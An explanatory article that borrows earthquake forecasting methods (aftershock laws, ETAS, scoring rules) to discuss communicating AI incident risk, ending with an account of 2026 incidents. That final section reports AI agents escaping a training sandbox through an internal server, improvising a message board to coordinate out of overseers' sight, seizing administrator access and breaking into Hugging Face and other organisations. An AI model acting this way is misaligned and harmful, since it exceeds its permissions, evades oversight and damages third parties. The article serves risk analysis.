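# Communicating how risk changes after a serious AI incident

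## Risk that rises after an event and then falls

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes major harm, comes close to causing it, or acts outside its developer's control. (Legal definitions are narrower.) After one occurs, people want to know whether another is more likely in the following days, and by how much. The laboratory that built the system and the regulator that oversees it have to decide the next day what to say about the coming week, often before investigators have found the cause. Seismologists face much the same question after large earthquakes. In several countries they answer it with probabilities, which jump after an earthquake and decline over the following weeks and months.

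No published scheme appears to apply this practice to AI incidents, so any lessons for AI are inferences. Some lessons do not apply to AI, but the vocabulary can be used with little change.

### The basic quantities

Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory normally has a 0.1% chance of a serious incident in any given week. This is its base rate, the long-run frequency of such events when nothing unusual has just happened. Seismologists call it the "background rate". Then an incident occurs, and analysts put the chance of another within seven days at 1%. This is a conditional risk, the probability of an event in a stated period given what has already happened. The stated period, here seven days, is the forecast window. The excess risk is the amount by which the recent event raises the current risk above the base rate, here 0.9 percentage points.

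The risk that week is ten times higher than usual, but there is still a 99% chance that nothing happens. Among a thousand laboratories in this position, about ten would have a second incident within the week, whereas about one would have an incident in an ordinary week. Someone who hears only about the tenfold rise may well expect another incident, while someone who hears only the 99% figure may not notice that anything has changed, since it was 99.9% before.

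In seismology, it is normal for the probability of a large earthquake to rise by a large factor and still be small. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, the report of an international commission that the Italian government appointed after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, give an example in which recent small earthquakes raise the chance of a large one from 0.01% to 1%, a "probability gain" of 100. They add that the forecaster has become less certain in one respect, because the forecast "nothing will happen" is more likely to be wrong at 1% than at 0.01%. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, puts the gains under favourable circumstances at 100 to 1,000, with the probability of a large earthquake still typically below 1% a day.

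The remaining term is the hazard rate, the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. It relates to the probability over a window much as speed relates to distance covered. In the example, the hazard rate is about 0.001 events a week in ordinary times and about 0.01 just after the incident. Over a year, a constant rate of 0.001 would give a 5% chance of at least one incident, and a constant rate of 0.01 would give a 41% chance. But a raised hazard rate falls over time. According to the United States Geological Survey (USGS), an earthquake sequence has about ten times as many aftershocks on its first day as on its tenth, because their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. If the excess risk in the example fell the same way by week (to half its initial level in the second week and a third in the third), the chance of another incident within the year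 would be about 9%. The chance for the first week alone is about 1%, so a percentage means very little unless its window is stated.

### Forecast and prediction

The 1% in the example is a forecast, which Jordan and colleagues define as a probability, greater than zero and less than one, that an event of a given size will occur in a given place and period. They define a prediction as a flat statement that such an event will or will not occur. They call a prediction that it will occur an alarm, and a prediction that it will not an "anti-alarm". Many people in L'Aquila understood officials' reassurances in the days before the earthquake as an anti-alarm. By this definition, a company that announces after an AI incident that the failure cannot happen again has also issued one.

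Nobody can reliably predict large earthquakes over days or weeks. Researchers have looked for warning signs in radon levels, groundwater, electrical signals and animal behaviour, among other things, and as of 2011 they had not found a working method. Jordan and colleagues explain why turning a forecast into a prediction, by raising an alarm whenever the probability passes some threshold, works badly for rare events. Suppose a regulator raises an alarm whenever the weekly risk of a serious AI incident reaches 1%. If the estimates are sound, about 99 of every 100 alarms at that level will be false. If the regulator moves the threshold to 5% and the risk never gets that high, there will be no false alarms, but every incident will arrive without warning. As long as the probability stays low, the rate of false alarms, the rate of missed incidents, or both will be high at any threshold. The alarm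 also gives less information than the forecast behind it, because it is the same whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

A single event cannot show that a 1% forecast was wrong, so forecasts have to be judged in bulk. Jordan and colleagues use two measures. Reliability is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Skill is how well the forecasts perform compared with a simpler reference method, such as always quoting the long-run average. A forecast can be reliable without showing skill. For example, it is reliable to say that an earthquake above magnitude 4 is nearly certain to strike somewhere in Italy within a year, but this shows no skill because the long-run average already implies it. The same is probably true of "There will be further AI incidents this year."

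Seismologists can make better forecasts than the long-run average alone would give because earthquakes cluster. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, describe how a 1999 debate in the journal *Nature* moved the field from asking whether earthquakes are predictable to asking how predictable they are. Their measure compares real earthquakes with a completely random process that has the same average rate. In the random process, knowing about past events doesn't help a forecaster predict when the next will come. The more tightly real earthquakes cluster, the more a forecaster gains from knowing what has just happened. Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014), in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*, describe earthquake probabilities as rising and falling with nearby seismic activity over days to years.

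Any application to AI depends on this assumption. If serious AI incidents were independent of one another and the base rate were well known, an incident last night would be no reason to change the estimate for next week. Raising the estimate makes sense only if one incident makes others more likely (seismologists call this triggering), if several incidents share a cause that is still present, or if the incident shows that the old base rate was too low. In the last case, the estimate should stay at the higher level.

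### Operational earthquake forecasting

Regularly giving out earthquake probabilities under official authority is called operational earthquake forecasting, and it is a separate task from the research that estimates them. Jordan and colleagues define it as the procedures for gathering and giving out "authoritative information about the time dependence of seismic hazards", so that communities can prepare for potentially damaging earthquakes. Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024) explain two of these terms in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, the main review of the field. "Operational" comes from meteorology and describes models that run automatically and on time. "Authoritative" means that the information comes from a trusted official body with legal responsibility for providing it, a status the body cannot give itself.

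In 2011 Jordan and colleagues surveyed China, Greece, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States and found that none had fully put such a system into practice. Few countries have one even now. Italy has run one since 2013. It computes earthquake probabilities for the following week every midnight and after every recorded earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more, in cells about ten kilometres across that cover nearly the whole country. The results go to a government risk commission and, more recently, to regional governments, but as of 2024 not to the public. New Zealand has published forecasts since a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in 2010. It issues them after particular earthquakes. At first they cover the next day, week and month and are updated at least daily, and New Zealand drops the daily forecast as activity declines.

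The United States has issued aftershock forecasts for California since 1989 and for the whole country since 2018. USGS now posts them for earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above in the contiguous states and magnitude 5 and above elsewhere in the country. Each forecast covers the next day, week, month and year. USGS waits at least 20 minutes before posting so that the magnitude estimate can settle. In Japan, according to *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (2026), the national weather agency issues an outlook for the days to weeks after a large earthquake. *Towards Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Switzerland* reports that Switzerland is developing its own system.

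Mizrahi and colleagues remark that arguably only Italy meets the 2011 definition in full. Oddly, Italy is also the country that keeps its forecasts from the public. New Zealand and the United States publish theirs, but mainly after an event, though New Zealand plans to move to regular national updates. An AI regulator would also have to choose between publishing regularly and publishing mainly after incidents. One drawback of a service that starts only after an incident is that it must explain both the ordinary and the raised level of risk in the same announcement.

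New Zealand's forecast of 28 November 2016, two weeks after the Kaikōura earthquake of magnitude 7.8, shows what such a product looks like. It gave the probability of one or more further earthquakes in the affected area:

| Forecast window | Magnitude 5.0–5.9 | Magnitude 6.0–6.9 | Magnitude 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 98% | 41% | 5% |
| 30 days | over 99% | 77% | 14% |
| 365 days | over 99% | 98% | 32% |

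The forecasters expected the rate of earthquakes to fall, but the probabilities grow down each column because the year includes the first week and 51 more. The expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more was 0.05 for the week and 0.39 for the year, so an average day in that year carried roughly a seventh of the risk of a day in the first week. Alongside the absolute figures, the forecasters told readers that they expected the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in the coming month to be about 50 times the long-term average.

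### Foreshock, mainshock and aftershock

The table includes earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more because a later earthquake can be larger than the first. In everyday speech an aftershock is a smaller tremor that follows the big one, so the word suggests that the worst is over. Seismologists call the largest earthquake in a sequence the mainshock, those before it foreshocks, and those after it aftershocks. *The U.S. Geological Survey's Guide to Communicating Aftershock Forecasts* (2025) describes these as relational terms with no bearing on the physical nature of the earthquakes. Because the labels depend on which earthquake is largest, nobody can assign them with confidence until the sequence has ended. In March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 struck off Japan, and seismologists called it a mainshock. Two days later the magnitude 9.1 earthquake that caused the tsunami struck, and the first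 one became a foreshock.

Such reversals are uncommon but not negligible. Mizrahi and colleagues cite Taroni (2023), who found that more than 10% of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more between 1980 and 2019 were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometres. USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock* (2024) gives a probability of about 5% that a larger earthquake will follow nearby within a week. The two figures are compatible because the first covers a much longer window and only large earthquakes.

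Between 1998 and 2016, Japan's weather agency issued aftershock forecasts in 15 cases with a method that ignored the possibility that a stronger earthquake could follow. In the 2016 Kumamoto sequence, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck 28 hours after one of magnitude 6.5. The agency accepted that its procedure was invalid and stopped issuing aftershock forecasts for the first week after a mainshock. Mizrahi and colleagues prefer the term "parent event" for an earthquake that sets off others, because it leaves open which will be the largest.

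The number of aftershocks per day falls with time, but their magnitudes do not, a distinction that people also misunderstand. A late aftershock is less likely than an early one but can be just as strong.

No figure comparable to Taroni's 10% exists for AI incidents, but the same reasoning seems to apply. The day after an incident, a laboratory cannot know whether it was the largest in a series or a minor early one. To describe whatever follows as a lesser aftereffect is to assume that the first incident was the largest. A forecast can avoid this assumption by giving a separate probability for an incident at least as serious as the one that just occurred.

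### Where the comparison with earthquakes breaks down

Earthquakes are a useful comparison because the people communicating the risk are in a very similar position. The events are rare and harmful, no one can say when the next will come, and the risk can multiply many times while staying low in absolute terms. Public bodies have also issued estimates of this risk for decades, so there is a record of what they told people and what then happened. But the physical process differs from AI in at least three ways that affect the estimates.

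AI systems change quickly, and a laboratory may replace its model or give its agents new permissions between one incident and the next. The faults under central Italy, by contrast, barely change from month to month, so a statistical model fitted to past earthquakes there can reasonably be applied to the next one. Exposure to AI incidents, which is the number of chances for one to occur, such as agent runs or hours of deployment, also changes. If exposure doubles within a few months, incidents may become more frequent even if each run is as safe as before.

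People can also fix the cause of an AI incident, whereas seismologists can only watch aftershocks decline. A developer can withdraw a model, revoke its credentials or close the security hole it used. A successful repair might remove most of the excess risk in a day, far faster than aftershocks fade. If the repair fails, or if other laboratories have the same flaw and have not fixed it, the risk might stay raised for as long as the flaw remains. The time since an incident is therefore a weaker guide to the remaining risk for AI than for earthquakes, and what people have done since then is presumably a better one.

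The record of serious AI incidents is also much shorter than the earthquake record, which seismologists already find limiting. Jordan and colleagues note that instrumental catalogues cover only about the last hundred years, while the more active faults around L'Aquila rupture every 500 to 2,000 years. *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* describes a forecasting model that its developers had to train on simulated earthquakes because the real catalogues are too short. AI agents that can act on their own for hours have existed for a few years at most, and their record of serious incidents, including those of 2026, is tiny by comparison. Seismologists can also use small earthquakes to help estimate the rate of large ones, because over the long run an active fault system produces them in a regular enough ratio, about 10,000 of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude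 6. Nobody has yet established a comparable ratio between minor and major AI failures.

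## How seismologists calculate the risk of another earthquake

Official earthquake forecasts in Italy, New Zealand and the United States rely mainly on a catalogue, which is a list of past earthquakes with their times, places and magnitudes. Seismologists use two rules to turn the catalogue into probabilities. One describes how quickly aftershocks become less frequent, and the other how common large earthquakes are compared with small ones. Seismologists found both rules by counting earthquakes, not by working out what causes them.

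### Two empirical laws

The Omori-Utsu law, which comes from work by Omori in 1894 and Utsu in 1961, gives the rate of aftershocks at time t after an earthquake:

N(t) = k / (t + c)^p

Time is usually measured in days, so N(t) is a hazard rate in earthquakes per day. The number k sets how many aftershocks there are overall, and the exponent p sets how fast their rate falls. Mizrahi and colleagues put p at about 1 in typical sequences, so the rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to time. The constant c, typically between a few seconds and a few minutes, stops the formula from giving an infinite rate at the moment of the earthquake. Seismologists disagree about whether c reflects the physics of earthquakes or only the difficulty of recording aftershocks in the first minutes.

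The Gutenberg-Richter law gives the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in some region and period:

N(M) = 10^(a − bM)

Active regions have a higher a. The value of b is usually close to 1, so the number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

### From a rate to a probability

In 1989 the USGS seismologists Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones joined the two laws in a formula that USGS still uses. The rate of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, at time t after an earthquake of magnitude Mm, is

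rate = 10^(a + b(Mm − M)) × (t + c)^(−p)

The second factor is the Omori-Utsu decay. The first factor replaces k and depends on the difference between M and the magnitude of the first earthquake, Mm. Here a measures productivity, meaning how many aftershocks an earthquake has for its size, and is different from the a in the Gutenberg-Richter law. When M equals Mm, the term with b is zero, so the chance of an equally large earthquake is the same after a magnitude 5 as after a magnitude 7.

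Reasenberg and Jones (1989) fitted the formula to 62 Californian aftershock sequences from 1933 to 1987 and used the median values (a = −1.67, b = 0.91, c = 0.05 days and p = 1.08) to define a "generic" sequence. *Computer Programs ASPAR, GSAS and ENAS and APROB* (Reasenberg, 1994) reprints the 1989 paper with a later correction.

Suppose an earthquake struck California yesterday, and someone asks for the chance of another at least as large in the coming week, from day 1 to day 8. Since M equals Mm, the first factor is 10^(−1.67), or 0.0214. The rate is then 0.020 a day on day 1 and 0.0022 a day on day 8. The expected number over the week is the area under the curve between those days:

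N = 0.0214 × (1.05^(−0.08) − 8.05^(−0.08)) / 0.08 = 0.040

The last step converts an expected number into a probability. If earthquakes arrive independently at the calculated rate, the chance of seeing none in the window is exp(−N), so the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−N) = 1 − exp(−0.040) = 0.039

or about 4%. When N is this small, P and N are nearly equal. They separate as N grows, because a probability cannot pass 100% (three expected earthquakes give a probability of 95%). The same steps give the rest of this table:

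| Seven-day window | Expected number, at least as large as the first | Probability, at least as large | Probability, at most one magnitude unit smaller, or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 8 | 0.040 | 3.9% | 28% |
| Days 7 to 14 | 0.012 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Days 30 to 37 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 2.7% |

All three windows are a week long, and the probability falls by more than a factor of ten in a month. Most of the danger comes even earlier. The probability of another earthquake at least as large is 10% for a week that starts about 15 minutes after the first.

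Jones and Reasenberg's *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California* also uses the rule of thumb that the tenth day has about a tenth as many aftershocks as the first. The rule is roughly right for the rate at the end of each day. But because aftershocks are so concentrated in the first hours, the generic formula gives the first full day about five times as many as the second and nearly 40 times as many as the tenth.

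Reasenberg and Jones first published probabilities as low as half of those in the table because they had made a mistake in the integration. They found it in 1994 while compiling data on the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles. By then the mistake had affected five years of public forecasts. The correction also weakened a piece of evidence for the model. In 1989 they had taken some confidence from how closely the model's probability of an equal or larger earthquake in the first week, 4.9%, matched the observed frequency in southern California, 5.6%. The corrected probability is 10.1%. *Updated California aftershock parameters* (2018) refitted the formula to sequences since 1980 and found lower productivity on average than the generic value. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too high for California today, although the method is sound.

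### When aftershocks have aftershocks

The Reasenberg-Jones formula attributes every aftershock to the first earthquake. In April 1990, six months after the magnitude 7.1 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco, a strong aftershock set off its own sequence, and the formula no longer fitted the data. It passed two standard tests of fit only when Reasenberg left out the data from that April onwards and from the first five hours, when the records were poor. USGS warns that the formula may also do badly in swarms, clusters of similar-sized earthquakes that may result from moving fluids or slow slip on a fault.

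The epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which Ogata introduced in 1988, allows every earthquake to trigger others, much as each infected person can infect more people. Without locations, a simple version is

rate(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(m_i − M_r)) × (t − t_i + c)^(−p)

The term μ is the base rate. The sum runs over every earthquake i before time t, where t_i is its time, m_i its magnitude and M_r the smallest magnitude in the model. Each past earthquake adds to the rate. Larger earthquakes add more, and each contribution decays over time by the Omori-Utsu law. In the full model, contributions also fall with distance.

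Suppose the base rate in some area is 0.1 earthquakes a week. A large earthquake last year still adds 0.2, and a moderate one last night adds 0.5, so the current rate is 0.8 a week. If another earthquake now occurs, the model cannot identify its cause, but it can give each source a probability equal to its share of the rate, a rule set out in *Question-driven ensembles of flexible ETAS models* (Mizrahi, Nandan and colleagues, 2022). Here there is a 1 in 8 chance that the new earthquake belongs to the base rate and a 5 in 8 chance that last night's earthquake triggered it.

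In *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019), Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues fitted the model to Californian earthquakes of magnitude 2.95 and above between 1981 and 2017. Their base rate comes to slightly less than one such earthquake a year in a square 100 kilometres on each side. The contribution of each past earthquake falls a little faster than one over the time elapsed, with an exponent of 1.17.

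The branching ratio, the average number of direct aftershocks per earthquake, has to be below 1. If it were above 1, each generation would on average be larger than the last and the cascade would never end. With a branching ratio of 0.5, one earthquake leads on average to one further earthquake over all generations (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on). With a ratio of 0.9, it leads on average to nine.

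These later generations make forecasts harder to compute. The ETAS formula gives the rate at this moment, but a forecast for next week must also allow for the aftershocks of earthquakes that have not happened yet. Forecasters therefore use a computer to simulate a random set of direct aftershocks, with times and magnitudes, then the aftershocks of each of those, and so on until there are no more. They repeat the simulation thousands of times, and the share of runs that contain a large earthquake is the forecast probability. In *Modeling the Asymptotic Behavior of Higher-Order Aftershocks with Deep Learning*, Mizrahi and Jozinović (2024) used 20,000 runs for each setting of the model, and each set of runs took 54 minutes on average. About 30% of the simulated earthquakes were aftershocks of aftershocks. They also trained a small neural network to reproduce the average result in under a thousandth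 of a second.

The extra work seems to improve forecasts. Nandan and colleagues tested one-year and five-year forecasts in six sets of experiments on past Californian data. A version of ETAS whose parameters varied by location consistently did better than the alternatives, including models that forecast only from the locations of past base-rate earthquakes.

In ETAS, a large aftershock raises the probability of another. In the older Reasenberg-Jones formula, it leaves the probability unchanged unless forecasters refit the parameters. After Northridge, people often asked Reasenberg and Jones why the probability of a large aftershock did not go down once one had occurred. They may have thought that a sequence has a fixed number of large aftershocks, so that one fewer now remained.

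### Updating the estimate during a sequence

Generic values describe an average aftershock sequence, but real sequences vary widely. *Forecasting large aftershocks within one day after the main shock* (Omi, Ogata and colleagues, 2013) compares two magnitude 6.8 earthquakes that struck about 40 kilometres apart in Japan, in 2004 and 2007. One had six to seven times as many aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more as the other. Among earthquakes of around magnitude 7, the number of aftershocks in the first 30 days can differ about tenfold.

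Forecasters therefore begin with the generic values and use Bayes' rule to revise them as aftershocks arrive. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a new sequence is equally likely to be ordinary or productive. An ordinary sequence averages 10 small aftershocks on the first day and 0.04 large ones in the following week, and a productive sequence averages twice as many of each. The initial probability of a large aftershock that week is the average over the two cases, about 5.8%. Seismologists then record 18 small aftershocks on the first day. That count is about 12 times as likely in a productive sequence as in an ordinary one, so the probability that this sequence is productive rises from 50% to 92%. The probability of a large aftershock rises to 7.4%, even though none has occurred yet.

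USGS does the same with a range of values for a instead of two. It usually leaves b, c and p at their generic values, because fitting several parameters to a single sequence can give unstable results. The forecasts start close to the generic ones and later depend mostly on the sequence itself. In Reasenberg and Jones's simulations, the sequence's own data carried more than half the weight within about 24 hours.

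A forecast based on one day of data can still be wrong. After the Northridge earthquake, the model that Reasenberg and Jones fitted to the first 24 hours of data put the productivity too high and the decay too slow, so it greatly overestimated the number of aftershocks in the following days. Models fitted to two or more days of data generally predicted the daily counts well.

### Incomplete records in the first hours

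Just after a large earthquake, aftershocks come so fast that their recordings overlap and the large ones hide the small ones. According to *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009), the smallest magnitude that a network reliably detects can rise temporarily by several units. Forecasters therefore have the least complete data when the danger is greatest. Omi and colleagues note that more than half of the strong aftershocks in the first months come within the first 24 hours.

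The gaps can push a forecast in either direction. If forecasters count too few aftershocks, they may underestimate the productivity of the sequence and leave out the further aftershocks that the missing ones will trigger. But most of the missing earthquakes are small, so large ones seem more common than they are. *Is Earthquake Replenishment Sufficient for Unbiased b-Value Estimation?* (2026) describes the usual result as an underestimate of b, which matters when forecasters extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones. If the true b is 0.91 and the estimate is 0.70, extrapolating across three magnitude units gives about four times too many large earthquakes.

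*Bayesian modelling of the temporal evolution of seismicity using the ETAS.inlabru R-package* (2022) describes a test of how much gaps in an earthquake catalogue affect the ETAS model's estimates. The researchers generated an artificial catalogue of 1,832 earthquakes, removed the ones that a large earthquake would have hidden, and fitted the model to the remaining 1,469. Losing a fifth of the events changed the estimates of how earthquakes trigger one another too much for an operational forecaster to ignore.

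*A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) reports that the Japanese and American agencies waited at least 24 hours after a large earthquake to announce their aftershock probabilities. Omi and colleagues proposed estimating how many aftershocks the network had missed instead of waiting. Their method gives each magnitude a probability of detection, which is low just after the mainshock, recovers over the following hours and drops again after each large aftershock. It then uses these probabilities to estimate the true number of aftershocks from those recorded.

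They tested this method on data from the magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in 2011. Using only the first day of data, it closely forecast aftershock rates for the following 30 days, and with three hours of data it gave good forecasts for the rest of the first day. They also fitted the ordinary Omori-Utsu formula directly to the incomplete first-day record. The formula matched that day well but clearly missed the later rates, so a close fit to early data did not mean the forecast would be good.

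The method still needs a reasonable number of recorded aftershocks. *Forecasting of the first hour aftershocks by means of the perceived magnitude* describes Greek sequences in which the catalogue typically held fewer than 20 aftershocks in the first two hours, too few for a stable result. The paper instead estimates the aftershock rate from ground motion in about the first 30 minutes, but it tests this only on past earthquakes. The simplest way to publish a forecast early is to use the generic values and state a wide range of uncertainty.

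Records of AI incidents will have gaps too, but the bias may be in the opposite direction. After a serious incident, laboratories and journalists presumably look harder for similar failures, so the number of reported minor incidents could rise even if the true number has not changed. Forecasters would then need to estimate how closely people were looking, as Omi and colleagues estimate what a seismic network can detect.

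### How seismologists test forecasts

Before seismologists test a forecast, they fix the region, the range of magnitudes, the time window and the earthquake catalogue they will score it against. In a prospective test, they compare the forecast only with earthquakes that happen after the forecaster has finished the model. An international group, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, has run many such tests on its own computers so that modellers cannot adjust their models during a test.

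Prospective tests take years, so most published evaluations use past earthquakes. In a pseudo-prospective test, researchers calibrate a model on data up to some past date, then forecast the period after it. They already know what happened in that period, which can affect their choices without their noticing. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a model should not be expected to score higher in future than it did on past data.

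A score also needs a benchmark. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network with 13,000 parameters that forecast where aftershocks would occur. After *Nature* published it, two other researchers matched its results with a two-parameter model. Of the 141 papers on earthquake forecasting with AI that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, about a third did not use a baseline, and most of the others used a weak one, such as the assumption that earthquakes occur at random.

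ETAS is now the usual benchmark, but its forecasts are sometimes wrong too. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a set of tests that compares ETAS with neural networks, includes the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010 in northern Mexico. ETAS and both neural networks in that comparison initially forecast too few aftershocks.

The comparison itself requires a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get the best average score by stating the true probability, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or playing down the risk. The logarithmic score is proper. It is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, and higher is better. The table shows how it treats four forecasts when the true risk is 1%:

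| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −0.001 | −0.070 |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.010 | −0.056 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.105 | −0.127 |

The honest forecast of 1% has the best average score. The 0% forecast scores highest in most windows, because nothing happens, but a single event permanently ruins its average. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares the logarithmic score with the Brier score, another proper rule, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome. On average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true risk. A laboratory that always called a repeat impossible would outscore one that estimated a true 1% risk at 3%. That seems a poor way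 to judge warnings, and is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score for AI incidents. The paper also proves that a third rule, which seismologists had used to rank models, was not proper in general. Its bias depended on which other forecasts were being compared.

Good models are hard to tell apart, even with sound scores. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, compared five Italian models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the coming week. The comparison covered 8,993 map cells and 5,514 days from 2005 to 2020. On a score closely related to the logarithmic score, the best model was a weighted average of three others. Its lead over one of those three, a version of ETAS, was small enough to be due to chance, and the ETAS model came first on a squared-error score. Because the weekly windows overlapped,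 each earthquake counted about seven times, and the test used only about 260 separate earthquakes. Fifteen years of data were enough to identify the weakest model but not to separate the top two. Several of the models also did poorly on reliability.

### Why rare events make testing slow

Suppose two analysts disagree about the risk of a serious AI incident. One puts it at 1% a week and the other at 0.1%. After 100 weeks, almost two years, there has been no incident. The chance of that is 0.99^100, or 37%, if the true risk is 1% a week, and 0.999^100, or 90%, if it is 0.1%. The evidence therefore favours the lower estimate, but only by about 2.5 to 1, even though the two estimates differ tenfold. If an incident happened in the following week, the evidence would favour the higher estimate by about 4 to 1.

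Ruling out the 1% estimate at the usual 5% significance level would take 299 weeks without an incident, nearly six years. Ruling out 0.1% would take 57 years. Both figures assume that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely for a technology that changes within months. Smaller errors are even harder to detect from outcomes, which may help explain why an error of up to a factor of two remained in California's public forecasts for five years.

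Seismologists get results sooner by testing models in thousands of places at once and on smaller, more frequent earthquakes. AI forecasters could similarly pool the records of many laboratories and include minor incidents. It is uncertain whether this would help much in forecasting serious incidents, since it is uncertain even for earthquakes. *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) found that adding data on small earthquakes substantially improved forecasts of other small earthquakes but made no significant difference to forecasts of large ones.

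## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and whether one makes another likelier

On 21 July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next ten weeks Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website. Several of the incidents made public after 21 July had happened before that date, the earliest in April, though the order of disclosure makes the events look like a large earthquake followed by aftershocks.

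### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The earliest sign in OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates from 20 April, when agents wrote a file to an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to get onto the internet through this server. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. From 13 May other agents came across such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

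By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed activity on the board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator access to the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

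Late on 4 July the server failed under the volume of agent activity. Staff who investigated the next day found that agents had taken administrator-level control, so they took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

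Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and they started a new message board the same day. On 10 July they found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run the company's live service. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's servers. Staff connected it with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

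The takeover behind the 4 July outage was arguably a serious AI incident itself, because the agents were acting outside OpenAI's control. A forecaster asked on 6 July about the risk in the coming week would have had good reason to give a probability above the base rate, because OpenAI was about to restart the same kind of test after a repair that covered only the known weaknesses. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

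It is harder to say how far above the base rate the forecaster should have gone. People know about these warnings because a serious incident followed them. To turn them into a probability, a forecaster would also need to know how often similar warnings led to nothing, and those cases rarely become public.

### Triggering inside one laboratory

Parts of OpenAI's account suggest triggering in the strict sense. The agents that started the new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made them more likely to think of a message board in the later test. The more serious forms of this behaviour, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common during one training run.

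The other link dates from 19 July, when agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server during their break-in and used it to regain administrator access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, documented a much faster spread within the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Within a few hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined it. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack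 was speeding up, over 90% quickly joined in.

Each agent's messages helped draw in others, much as aftershocks set off further aftershocks, but this all happened within one incident. An analyst would find extremely strong triggering if they counted each agent's part in the attack as a separate event, and none if they counted the whole episode as one. Neither result would show whether an incident at one laboratory makes another more likely elsewhere.

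The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, so the only evidence that training carried the behaviour forward is OpenAI's own.

### When the other incidents happened

The table lists the date of each incident beside the date it became public. Most of the disclosure dates come from an Associated Press article, *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026).

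| Incident | Occurred | Disclosed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | April at the earliest, 23 July at the latest | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure |
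| Anthropic and OpenAI models take unsanctioned actions in UK government tests | July | 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute discovered them in its own testing |
| Meta model breaks into one company | Before 5 August | 5 August | Meta announced it a week after Anthropic's disclosure |
| OpenAI agents fill a German software wiki with posts | Before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers found the posts |
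| Google model breaks into three companies | May | 18 September | A newspaper asked Google about it |
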